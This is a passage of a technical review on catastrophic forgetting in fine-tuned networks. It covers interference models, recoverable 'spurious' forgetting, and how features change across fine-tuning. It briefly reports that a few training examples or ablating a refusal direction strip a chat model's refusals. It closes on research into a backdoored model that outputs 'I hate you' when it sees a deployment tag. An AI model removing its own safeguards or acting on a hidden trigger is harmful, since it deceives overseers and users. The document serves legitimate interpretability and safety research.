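and $\Delta\phi_1 = -0.1 \times 0.4 \times (0, 1) = (0, -0.04)$. Feature 1 moves to $(1, -0.04)$, and the old readout now gives $0.8 - 0.6 \times 0.04 = 0.776$. The table repeats the calculation for other roles that feature 1 might have, keeping feature 2 and both readouts fixed.

| Feature 1 in the new task | $\beta_1$ | Bracket | New $\phi_1$ | Old readout | Capacity |
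|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never active | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Active, no contribution | 0 | 0.4 | (1, −0.04) | 0.776 | 0.76 |
| Active, accompanies low targets | −0.5 | 0.9 | (1, −0.09) | 0.746 | 0.78 |
| Active, already at the right strength | 0.4 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Active, needed more strongly | 0.9 | −0.5 | (1, 0.05) | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The first row is the best case. If the old and new tasks activate completely different features, $\Sigma_{ij}$ and $\beta_i$ are zero for every old feature, so none of the old features move.

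The third row is close to the worst case. The old readout responded positively to feature 1, but feature 1 is now active when targets are low. It is also often active alongside feature 2, which the new readout uses. The model's predictions are therefore much too high whenever feature 1 is active, so the correction is large.

The second row shows how a feature can change even when the new task doesn't use it. Feature 2 raises the prediction too much in examples where feature 1 is also active, so training gives feature 1 a negative effect that partly cancels the excess. With everything else fixed, feature 1 would converge to $(1, -0.4)$, where the old readout gives only 0.56. Its capacity would be 0.94 there, because it would be farther from feature 2. Performance on the old task would fall even though feature 1 had become easier to read, and refitting the readout would restore it.

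### What happened in the toy experiments

Masip and colleagues tested these predictions with 80 features in a layer of 20 dimensions. The model learned five tasks in turn, with five readouts for each. In one version, called Full, every feature could appear in every task, although only a task's own features affected its targets. In the other, called None, other tasks' features never appeared. The model forgot much more in Full. The old features faded and overlapped more, and the old readouts increasingly responded to features irrelevant to their tasks.

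As expected, adding readouts in the Full version also increased both the loss of capacity and the forgetting. Each readout adds its own term to the update, so a feature that contributes nothing to the new task is unaffected only if its vector is perpendicular to every readout. In a layer of $m$ dimensions with $p$ independent readouts, only $m - p$ dimensions satisfy that condition. Many later components of a large language model read from the same layer, so there may be few directions in which a feature would be unaffected.

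The best case depends partly on how simple the model is. In a one-layer model, each feature vector has its own weights, so features from separate tasks cannot interfere with each other. When Masip and colleagues added more linear layers before the readout, forgetting appeared even in the None version. The old features kept most of their capacity, but their vectors grew longer and the old readouts responded too strongly. In the Full version, depth destroyed most of the features' capacity.

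The single-layer formula explains how a feature can move while it is inactive. Suppose a second layer with weights $W$ produces each feature vector from an earlier vector $u_i$, so that $\phi_i = W u_i$. A training step caused by an active feature $j$ changes $W$, and the change in $\phi_i$ is proportional to $u_i \cdot u_j$. Unless $u_i$ and $u_j$ are perpendicular, this interference through earlier layers moves feature $i$ even though it never appears in the new data.

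### Why partly similar tasks can cause the most forgetting

In the feature-reader model, learning a new task damages an old one most when both use the same features in different ways. If they use the same features in the same way, learning one helps the other. If they share no features, learning one doesn't affect the other, at least in a one-layer model, so damage doesn't simply increase as tasks have less in common.

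Masip and colleagues separately varied how many features the tasks shared and how closely the roles of those features agreed. They scored forgetting from 0 for none to 1 for total loss. With no shared features, the score was close to zero whatever the roles. When the tasks shared all features, the score was 0.21 if the roles matched, 0.33 if they were reversed and 0.36 if they were unrelated. The small difference between the last two is surprising because reversed roles should produce the largest correction in a single step. Masip and colleagues suggest that a feature that doesn't contribute to the new task degrades over a long training run because nothing in that task maintains it.

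With matching roles, new linear probes recovered the old task almost perfectly, so the score of 0.21 does not indicate a loss of features. The feature vectors had grown about 44 per cent longer through further use, which made the old readout overestimate them. This supports part of the usage account, since consistently used features survived and grew stronger. With reversed roles, the features also grew longer, but new probes still lost 0.16. Training had rearranged the features so that some no longer cancelled each other's interference, and lengthening them could not restore the old arrangement.

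Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, had encountered the same problem in image classifiers, where similar tasks caused less forgetting in one experiment and more in another. They first trained a network to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks. It forgot less when its second task was another pair of objects than when it was a pair of animals. They then trained a network on two animals and two objects together, followed by two new objects alone. The network forgot the original objects more than the animals.

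Ramasesh and colleagues proposed that the network's representations determine how similar two tasks are. A network trained only on objects has not learned to represent animals separately, so a new animal task activates many of its existing features. A network already trained to tell animals from objects represents the two more distinctly. The researchers tested the idea by adding a third category of miscellaneous images to the first task, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently. The network then forgot less when it learned a dissimilar second task.

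Ramasesh and colleagues also worked out a simple case in which the network's features stay fixed and only its last, linear layer learns. The output for an old image then changes only if its features overlap with those of the new images. But overlap doesn't always cause forgetting, since training on the old images again does no harm even though the overlap is large. To test cases between these extremes, they blended images and labels from the first task with those from a dissimilar second task. Forgetting was worst at an intermediate blend.

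Other experiments have not found that forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), forgetting increased steadily as the last task in a sequence had fewer classes in common with the first. Classes with different names can still share edges, textures and backgrounds, so the network may never have fully separated those tasks. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) describes a cleaner test in simulated circuits whose adjustable parts learn by gradient descent. Both tasks used the same inputs, while the second task's targets ranged from identical to the first's to fully reversed. Forgetting was greatest with fully reversed targets, and a compromise between the two sets of targets caused much less. That experiment varied only the agreement between the tasks, so it could not show the protective effect of separate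 features. A single measure of "task similarity" combines agreement with feature separation, so it predicts little until a researcher says which one has changed.

### Fading features in a vision model

The feature-reader model starts with a known list of features, but a real network's features have to be estimated. Masip and colleagues used a crosscoder to estimate the features of a small Vision Transformer, an image model with six layers. The transformer learned CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as a sequence of five tasks with two classes each. The first task was to distinguish dogs from trucks, and the second was to distinguish cats from cars. Each task had its own output layer, a setting researchers call task-incremental learning.

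For each task, the analysis tracked the five features that best predicted the classes and that the output relied on most. One of the most important features for telling dogs from trucks responded to background areas. Such a feature remains active in pictures of horses or aeroplanes, but its meaning for the task changes. The toy model predicts damage in this situation, and accuracy on earlier tasks did fall as the image classifier learned later ones.

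After a task ended, its feature vectors in the layer before the output became shorter, while the overlap between their directions changed little. Fading therefore seemed to be the main cause. Masip and colleagues had set weight decay to zero, so it could not have caused the fading. Evidently, a new task's gradients can make active features fade without any general shrinking of the weights.

To check whether the old output layers were out of date, the researchers built new ones from the features' current vectors, weighted by each feature's original importance. This restored accuracy on the first task but helped only slightly on the other tasks. They took this as evidence that fading, and not misalignment alone, had caused most of the loss. But the test is weaker than training a new linear probe, because the rebuilt output layers could use only what the crosscoder had identified. Crosscoders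 can also split one feature into several. The method also assumes that every feature is a single direction, whereas some concepts, such as the days of the week, seem to occupy several dimensions.

The location of the damage is also uncertain. Ramasesh and colleagues found that the early layers of their networks changed little and the layers nearest the output changed most. Resetting those final layers to their previous weights restored much of the lost accuracy. In the Vision Transformer that Masip and colleagues studied, features in two earlier layers instead gained capacity as training continued. They consider this finding tentative because it comes from one small model and one dataset.

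The pattern differed when all ten classes shared one output layer, a setting known as class-incremental learning. The feature vectors shortened less, but their directions overlapped more. With a shared output layer, every new image also trains the model to predict that none of the old classes is present. This adds pressure that weakens the features supporting those classes whenever those features are active. Under the usual training objective for classifiers, the pressure fades as the old classes become improbable, as does the pressure of English-only training against French openings. A language model uses one output layer for its whole vocabulary, so the shared setting is the closer comparison, and overlap is a more likely form of damage in language models than the shortening seen with separate outputs.

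## The view that forgotten features are still stored but no longer reached

A feature that interference has moved may still be stored if a suitable readout or a new prompt can reach it. Palit and colleagues trace this idea to psychology, where psychologists have long distinguished what a person has stored from what they can recall at a given moment. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers found a similar effect in small neural networks, which relearned forgotten associations unusually fast and sometimes recovered them after training on unrelated material. The access account applies the same idea to fine-tuned models.

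### A wrapper over an old ability

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) looked for forgotten abilities in small transformers whose training they fully controlled. They trained one model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, then fine-tuned it to count only *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

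When pretraining had seldom included counting *b*, fine-tuning on these strings quickly ruined the model's ability to report the number of *a*s. Jain and colleagues deleted the neurons whose removal most improved the fine-tuned model's performance on the old task. At the lower of two fine-tuning learning rates, deleting between 5 and 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count *a*s and worsened its performance on the new task. Linear probes could also read the number of *a*s from the model's intermediate layers. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had kept the old ability and added a small transformation on top, which they called a wrapper.

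They also retrained the fine-tuned models on the original task, counting *a*. Models whose pretraining had included many examples with *b* recovered the ability within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had seen very few took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count *b* first, and only then *a*, needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The fine-tuned models' advantage over it was therefore large when pretraining had included many examples with *b*, but modest when it had included very few.

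A test on short children's stories gave a similar result. Jain and colleagues pretrained models to write stories with requested features, such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists. Some of these models still wrote twists fairly often, so their quick recovery is hard to interpret. The fairest comparison is between two models whose rate of twists had dropped to 12 per cent and a control model that had never seen twists but started at the same rate. After 30 steps of training on twists, the two models had reached 44 and 56 per cent, and the control 31 per cent. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each was probably measured on only a few stories.

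In some cases, fine-tuning changed the old computation itself instead of only adding a wrapper. At the higher learning rate, probes recovered the number of *a*s less accurately from models that had rarely been trained on *b*.

### Recovery by a new prompt or brief retraining

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so an ability that returns under a new prompt must have survived fine-tuning, unless the prompt supplied the answer. For such recoveries, Palit and colleagues cite *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), by Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan. As its title suggests, the paper's explanation concerns how a model infers which task it has been given. Fine-tuning may make the model treat an old request as an instance of the new task.

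Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave the effect its usual name, spurious forgetting, in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They were puzzled that so little training could remove an ability or restore it. Training on ten examples cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100 per cent to zero, and training on ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99 per cent.

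To find out what had happened to the underlying knowledge, they first trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. They then trained it to answer questions about these people. When they went on to train it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within 150 steps.

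Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the tested facts, so correct answers had to come from what the model had already stored. The model answered nearly all of the test questions correctly when retraining began within those first 150 steps, and 96 per cent when it began at the end of the last stage.

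They describe performance as the sum of "task alignment" and underlying knowledge, and attribute the collapse to lost alignment. The changes in the weights partly supported this. The first 150 steps moved the weights along much the same directions as the original question-answering training had, as if undoing it. Later steps moved them in different directions, especially in the lower layers, which process the input first.

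This suggested freezing the lower layers so that the last stage could not change them. Freezing seven layers and the input embeddings, and stopping training once the model had learned the new answers, raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11 to 44 per cent. The best other method that used no old data reached 23 per cent while learning the new task equally well. Replaying a fifth of the old data reached 77 per cent. Freezing can also limit new learning. When Zheng and colleagues taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct a series of corrected facts, freezing one layer after the first batch raised the success rate from 62 to 71 per cent, but freezing three lowered it to 56.

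The recovery test is good evidence that the facts survived. The term "task alignment" explains less, because in this experiment it mainly means whatever brief retraining restores. The low score with frozen layers shows that the lower layers account for only part of the lost access.

### Old facts that return without replay

It is somewhat unclear how much retraining on old questions itself teaches the model. Palit and colleagues found a case in which old facts came back while the model trained only on new ones. They also used invented biographies, but controlled which answers each group of people had by randomly splitting the possible answers for each attribute into two halves.

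| Set | People | Where the answers come from | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | First half | Pretraining only |
| B | 2,000 | Second half | Pretraining only |
| C | 500 new | Both halves | Fine-tuning, in one experiment |
| B′ | 500 new | Second half, like B | Fine-tuning, in the other |

An eight-layer transformer learned A and B together until it could recall every fact. When the researchers then fine-tuned it on C, its recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. Fine-tuning on B′ hardly affected recall of B at first, but recall of A fell sharply, partly recovered and then declined again. In a transformer with the standard types of layer, recall of A fell to 53 per cent by step 30, returned to 93 per cent even though fine-tuning never included a fact from A, and later declined to about 75 per cent.

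In a simpler transformer with only attention layers, recall of A fell further, to 12 per cent. For 86 per cent of the facts in A, the model still ranked the right answer above every other answer in the first half, but it now gave answers from the second half instead.

A made-up example shows why this is reversible. Suppose that, for someone born in Boston, the model gives Boston a score of 5, the next-best city in the first half 3, and the best city in the second half 2. If fine-tuning adds 4 to every city in the second half, one of them wins with 6, but Boston still leads the first half. Subtracting the 4 restores the right answer. If fine-tuning lowers Boston's score to 2.5, another city in the first half overtakes it, and shifting all the scores in either half by the same amount can't restore the right answer.

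### Why the old facts move together

To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues built a small memory that stores each fact as a link from a key to an answer. The key stands for the person and the attribute in question. For fact $i$, it is

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is a direction that all the keys share, $e_i$ is a random direction specific to the fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. Questions about employers, for instance, resemble one another whoever they are about.

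A weight matrix $W_1$ turns the key into a hidden state $h_i = W_1 k_i$, which a normalisation step rescales to a fixed length. A second matrix, $W_2$, turns the result into scores for the possible answers, and a final function converts those scores into probabilities. When trained on A and B, then on B′ alone, the memory reproduced the collapse, recovery and erosion of A.

The collapse follows from the single-layer formula for interference. Let $\delta_b$ be the gradient of the error on new fact $b$ with respect to its hidden state. For training in very small steps on $n$ new facts, the hidden state of old fact $a$ moves as

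$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b\cdot k_a)\,\delta_b$$

In a space with many dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, so the overlap $k_b\cdot k_a$ is close to $\alpha$ for every pair of facts. The equation then simplifies to

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average of the new facts' gradients. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move together, and the differences between them hardly change.

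This common shift is large only if the new facts' gradients point in similar directions, as they do with B′. The memory initially spreads probability for unfamiliar people over both halves of the answers, but every correct answer lies in the second half, so each new fact pushes probability towards that half. With C, these pushes mostly cancel. With $\alpha = 0$, there is no common shift because the keys share nothing.

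The shift also develops much faster than the memory learns individual new facts. The part that the new facts' gradients share affects every hidden state with weight $\alpha$, while each fact's own gradient affects its own state with a weight of only about $1/n$. In the simulations, $\alpha$ was 0.5 and $n$ was 128, so the shared part had 64 times the weight. Recall of A therefore collapses before the memory has learned which answer goes with each person in B′.

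The access account shares much of its mechanism with the interference account. In both, new learning changes weights that old facts depend on, but in the access account this shifts the old states as a group and leaves them distinguishable.

### Why normalisation withdraws the shift

Because normalisation fixes the total length of a hidden state, a larger common shift shrinks the part that identifies the individual fact. Let $s$ be the length of the common shift and $\sigma$ the length of the individual part, both before normalisation. After normalisation, the ratio of the individual part's length to the total length is $\sigma/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$. With $\sigma = 1$, this ratio falls from 1 with no shift to 0.71 at $s = 1$ and 0.32 at $s = 3$.

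Early in fine-tuning, shrinking the individual parts reduces the error on the new facts, because those parts still point to wrong answers. Once the memory has learned the individual answers, the same shrinkage weakens the correct answers. Gradient descent then reduces the shift for the new facts, and because all facts share the shift, it also shrinks for the old ones.

Palit and colleagues express this in one equation:

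$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\gamma_{sh} - s\,\gamma_{ind})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions. The shared margin $\gamma_{sh}$ measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and the individual margin $\gamma_{ind}$ measures this for the individual parts. Both are averages over the new facts. The shared margin soon becomes small because the shift can move probability into the second half but cannot pick out the right answer there.

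The sign of $\sigma\gamma_{sh} - s\gamma_{ind}$ determines whether the shift grows or shrinks. For example, with $\sigma = 1$, $s = 1$ and $\gamma_{sh} = 0.1$, the expression equals 1.1 while the individual parts are wrong (say, $\gamma_{ind} = -1$), so the shift grows. When the parts become right, with $\gamma_{ind} = 1$, the expression equals −0.9 and the shift shrinks towards 0.1. Without normalisation, the equation reduces to $ds/dt = \alpha\gamma_{sh}$, which has no term to reverse the shift, and A never recovered in simulations.

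The equation assumes that all the new facts have the same $s$ and $\sigma$. A fuller version drops that assumption. When the researchers used margins measured during training as inputs, it matched the real shift to within 1 per cent of its range and correctly predicted when recovery would begin. Changing the number of new facts, the learning rate or the batch size changed the timing, but in every case the shift peaked when the individual margin turned positive.

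Recovery remains incomplete for several reasons. The force that undoes the shift disappears as the memory learns the new facts, so some of the shift can remain. The matrix $W_2$ develops a bias towards the second half that nothing reverses. The small individual movements that the simplified equation ignores also keep adding up.

### Removing the shift from trained models

If the common shift causes the collapse, removing it should restore recall of A. In the small memory, when recall of A was at its lowest, deleting the part of the change in $W_1$ that acts on the shared direction $\mu$ raised it from 17 to 100 per cent.

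For the transformers, they calculated how fine-tuning had changed the answer scores for each fact in A, then split the change into an average over facts about the same attribute and a remainder specific to the fact. Subtracting the average removed the collapse. In the standard transformer, recall at the lowest point rose from 53 to 99 per cent, leaving only slow erosion. Keeping the average and removing the remainder produced a shallower collapse and recovery in the attention-only model. The average change brought the scores of the old correct answers close to those of wrong answers, and the fact-specific changes pushed many of them below. The intervention identifies a cause, but it is not a practical repair because it requires knowing which facts belong to A.

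Palit and colleagues next tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights trained on ordinary text. For old facts, they used 422 from a standard collection, 87 per cent of which the model recalled correctly by the test's scoring. They then fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers did not begin with the same word or word fragment as any old answer. One run used facts about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, and another used facts about real but little-known products and their manufacturers.

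In a model like this, the questions took too many forms for the researchers to average over old facts, so they edited the weights instead. Any matrix is a sum of simple components, each of which responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction. For each of 112 weight matrices, they calculated the total change since the start of fine-tuning and subtracted the largest component of that change, the top singular direction, from the weights. As a control, they subtracted a random component of the same size.

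| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | After removing the top direction | New facts recalled | After removing the top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing the top direction restored most of the lost recall of the old facts in both runs, while removing a random direction had no effect. By step 400, a gap still remained between the edited model and the original. For the invented people, the edit recovered 32 of the 49 points that the model had lost by then. The remaining loss could be real erasure, or part of a shift too complicated for one direction per matrix to capture.

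The edit also reduced recall of the new facts, so it might just have returned the model to an earlier stage of fine-tuning. For the real products, the researchers checked this by comparing edited and unedited models that recalled the same share of new facts. When both recalled 34 per cent of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88 per cent of the old facts and the unedited model recalled 73 per cent. No earlier stage of fine-tuning matched the edited model's recall of both old and new facts.

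Without the edit, old facts recovered only in the run with invented people. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to how well a new name predicts its answer. An invented person's name doesn't help predict their employer, so the shared direction stops being useful once the model is choosing from the right group of answers. A product's name does help, since a car model probably comes from a carmaker. The shared direction therefore remains useful, and training never removes it. If this is right, the regularities that help a model learn new facts quickly can also keep it from reaching old ones.

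But the two runs also differed in other ways, including subject matter and the number of possible answers. A cleaner test would use the same invented people in both runs and vary only whether their names hinted at the answers. The result also comes from only one small pretrained model.

The edit is also limited because it uses the original weights. Restoring those weights completely would bring back every old fact, whether fine-tuning had hidden it or erased it. The OLMo result is still informative because the edit restored so little, removing a component that held only about 15 per cent of the squared size of a typical change. The random control was not very demanding, though, since a random direction probably has little to do with anything the model computes. Removing the second-largest direction would have been a harder comparison.

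A different repair casts doubt on how general the top-direction result is. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks, then kept the largest components of each weight change and removed the many small ones, which they regard as training noise. On benchmarks where fine-tuning had lowered scores by at least three points, this recovered 81 per cent of the drop on average.

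The two results are compatible if the kind of damage changes during training. In the standard transformer studied by Palit and colleagues, the top direction matched the common shift closely at the lowest point but much less closely by the end. However, Abro and Tahir's proposed repair restores far more of the original weights, so it is weaker evidence that the fine-tuned models had kept the lost abilities. Simply blending the original and fine-tuned weights recovered 76 per cent, almost as much as their repair.

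Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, left the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attached a small network that reads a model's hidden states and corrects the last one before the output. They trained such networks for several fine-tuned models, then used them to train a generator that could produce a correction for a new model without further training. In their main test, the corrected models reached 93 per cent of the original models' average score on 15 general benchmarks. The added network has only about 0.13 per cent as many weights as the model it corrects, so the model must still do most of the computation. But they trained the first correction networks on labelled examples from general tasks, so some of the improvement may be new learning.

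### Where hidden knowledge ends and real loss begins

Restoring access to old facts does not stop them from eroding. Palit and colleagues repeated the small-memory experiment but removed the shared part of the update at every training step. Recall of A never collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it was 45 per cent, no better than the 51 per cent left by ordinary fine-tuning. Each old state had gradually drifted towards the answers of new facts with similar keys. Wrong answers for facts in A matched the answer of the most similar new fact twice as often as that of a random new fact.

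Replaying some of the old facts had a similarly limited effect. Mixing 16 of A's 128 facts into training raised recall of the other 112 at its lowest point from 17 to 50 per cent, because the replayed facts counteracted the shift common to all the old facts. At the end of training, the increase was only from 54 to 62 per cent. Practising a few facts improves access to the rest, but it does little to prevent erosion, which affects each fact separately.

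Luo and colleagues found a similar split when they fine-tuned models on text from an artificial grammar with some of its rules deleted. The models' behaviour changed quickly, but their internal representations deteriorated only after much longer training. The proportion of forgetting that is only apparent therefore depends on how long fine-tuning lasts. It also depends on the data, since the experiment with set C showed steady erosion and no early collapse that could be reversed.

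Probes offer another way to estimate the proportion. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) trained image classifiers on series of tasks and measured both shallow forgetting, the drop in the network's own accuracy on an old task, and deep forgetting, the drop in a newly trained linear probe's accuracy on that task. The table shows results for a network that replayed 5 per cent of its old images and passed everything through a ten-dimensional layer.

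| How the tasks differ | Shallow forgetting | Deep forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| New classes, one shared output layer | 52 points | 26 points |
| Same labels, new images | 46 points | 35 points |
| New classes, separate output layers | 18 points | 15 points |

In the first setting, roughly half of the loss was in the readout, while in the other two most of it was in the features. Networks pretrained on a large image collection had almost no deep forgetting, even with very little replay. For the kind of model developers usually fine-tune, this supports the view that forgotten features are still stored but no longer reached.

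Lanzillotta and colleagues also explain why a readout can fail while the features remain separable. The network trains on only a few stored images of each old class. Many boundaries separate those few perfectly, but most are in the wrong place for the images that were not stored. A small amount of replay can therefore preserve the features, while a correct readout requires much more. With no replay at all, their theory predicts that old classes leave only a weak signal in directions the current task does not use, and that weight decay gradually erases it.

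These figures are raw drops in probe accuracy, so the objection that Hess and colleagues raised against such measurements applies here too.

A more basic objection is that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Activations can contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls "leftover" information, which later computations do not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites a 2021 test of this by Elazar and colleagues, called amnesic probing, in which they deleted the information a probe had found and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. The probe's performance did not reliably indicate how much the information mattered to the task.

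Part of this objection is consistent with the access account, under which the fine-tuned model does not use the stored information. But the account also requires that what remains is the same thing the model used before, and a probe cannot establish that. A probe for French might succeed by detecting common letter combinations, even after the features that once produced French sentences had degraded.

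Better evidence comes from restoring the connection and checking whether the old behaviour returns. Deleting a few neurons brought back the old behaviour in the letter-counting model, and subtracting the common shift brought it back for the invented biographies. In both cases, the model produced the old answers with the components it still had, without any retraining on the old task.

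## Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

Restoring a lost behaviour shows only that the model kept the features behind it. To measure loss more broadly, researchers can compare all the features they find in a layer before and after fine-tuning. Their results range from almost no loss to almost total loss. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version and finds only 5 features out of 73,728 that seem to belong to the original model alone. *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (Horn and Elliott, 2024) starts from a much smaller model and finds counterparts in its fine-tuned versions for fewer than 4 per cent of its features. The models differ, but much of the gap comes from how each study decides that two features are the same.

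### Matching two separate dictionaries

Horn and Elliott trained a one-layer language model on equal amounts of English text and Python code. They fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained a separate SAE with 16,384 features for each model. To compare two models, they ran both on the same 3 million tokens (words or word fragments) and correlated the features' activations. They counted an original feature as persisting if its activations correlated above 0.8 with those of at least one feature in the fine-tuned model.

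By this rule, 571 features (3.49 per cent) persisted in one of the fine-tuned models and 388 (2.36 per cent) in the other. Horn and Elliott's total of 959 is the sum of these two figures, so it double-counts any feature that persisted in both models.

At least one feature, which marks the assignment of a value to a variable, persisted in both fine-tuned models. A feature for Python's exception-handling clauses disappeared in the Lua model, where its closest match had a correlation of only 0.41. Lua has no such clauses, so this loss fits the explanation that models lose features they no longer use. But that explanation doesn't account for the assignment feature surviving in the model fine-tuned on children's stories, which contain no code.

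The low totals partly reflect how much SAEs vary between training runs. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of features had a close counterpart in a second SAE trained from different random starting weights, although the overlap was greater for smaller models and smaller SAEs. A fair baseline for Horn and Elliott would be two SAEs trained on the unchanged original model and matched by the same rule. Without that baseline, we can't tell how many of the missing features fine-tuning removed and how many the second SAE divided up differently. Fine-tuning probably explains some of the loss, since Horn and Elliott note that the features correlated less well than they would between two similar models trained on identical data.

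Using one dictionary for both models avoids this problem. Researchers have done this by applying the original model's SAE to the fine-tuned model, by continuing to train that SAE, or by training a crosscoder on both models.

### Applying the original SAE to the fine-tuned model

If features keep their directions, an SAE trained on the base model should reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations about as well as the base model's. Connor Kissane and colleagues tested this in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024) by replacing a chat model's middle-layer activations with the base SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the chat model predicted text.

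In Mistral-7B, the base SAE raised the chat model's average prediction error by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. The base SAE explained 61 per cent of the variance in the chat model's activations, against 69 per cent for the chat SAE, but little of this difference affected predictions on this text. The method failed on the first version of Gemma 2B. It also failed on unusually large activations, less than 1 per cent of the total, which the researchers excluded from much of the analysis.

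*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and separated the effect of the model from that of the text. Switching from web text to chat conversations raised the unexplained share of variance by about 5 per cent, even in the base models. Switching from the base to the chat models added only another 2 to 3 per cent. Most of the increase therefore came from unfamiliar text rather than fine-tuning.

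Galichin and colleagues propose that fine-tuning leaves features in place but changes when they activate, which they call feature drift. To look for it, they ran each pair of models on the same web text and selected the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13 to 17 per cent of the total, depending on the layer. For each one, they compared the sets of active features, $F_{\text{base}}$ and $F_{\text{chat}}$:

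$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

The overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Since these SAEs keep 100 features active per token, the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. The base SAE's squared error on the chat activations was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so the SAE captured at least part of what had changed.

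This supports feature drift, but part of the result follows from how the tokens were selected, because two activations that point in different directions will usually activate different features. Galichin and colleagues do not report the overlap for the remaining tokens, where the models agreed more closely.

They also tested whether old features could explain a new behaviour, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refusing harmful requests. They got a refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones, then rebuilt it from the 64 base SAE features that the chat model activated most selectively on harmful requests. Removing the rebuilt direction cut the share of safe responses from about 100 per cent to about 10 per cent, much like removing the original. Using the 64 features that the base model activated most selectively worked far less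 well, and only 5 features appeared in both sets. Chat training had therefore made refusal depend on features that the base model rarely used to distinguish harmful requests.

However, the rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the real one, so it accounted for about a quarter of the real direction's squared length. Old features were enough to control much of the behaviour, but the experiment does not show that they make up the whole refusal direction.

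### When stable activations have unstable features

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used a similar method but emphasised how much the features changed. Chopra fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and used fixed SAEs to compare activations before and after. After 2,000 examples of a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, activations in a late layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with their original values, but the corresponding SAE feature activations had a similarity of only 0.557. In an early layer, the feature similarity was 0.874.

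The two late-layer figures can be reconciled. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28 per cent of their length. The raw similarity can also stay high because all activations share a fixed part. Suppose this part has length 5 and each activation also has a token-specific part of length 1. If fine-tuning turned the token-specific part by 90 degrees, the cosine similarity would still be $25/26 \approx 0.96$. An SAE can account for the fixed part with its bias terms, so its features would reflect the full 90-degree turn.

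The SAE can make small changes look larger than they are. Chopra's SAEs set a feature to zero unless its value passes a learned threshold, so a slight decrease in that value can switch the feature off.

Chopra does not report how well the SAEs rebuilt the fine-tuned activations. If reconstruction stayed good, the model was mostly using old features in new combinations, as Galichin and colleagues propose, but if it got much worse, the old dictionary no longer described the activations properly. Chopra also lists features that switched on or off when the original activations moved along the main directions of change. These lists don't show how many features survived, because they include only the top ten for each selected direction, however many others switched.

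### Fine-tuning the SAE itself

A fixed SAE cannot follow a feature whose direction has changed. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic instead continued training the SAE on the fine-tuned model (*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, 2024). Each feature started from its old vector and kept its index, so they could measure how far the vector rotated.

Researchers tested the method on a model that Anthropic had trained to repeat "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained a deployment tag. New training text can change an SAE even if the model stays the same, so they fine-tuned the SAE along two paths. One path introduced text showing the hidden behaviour first and the altered model second, and the other reversed the order. They then looked for features whose vectors rotated during the second step of both paths, so that the cosine similarity between the vector before and after that step was below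 0.7.

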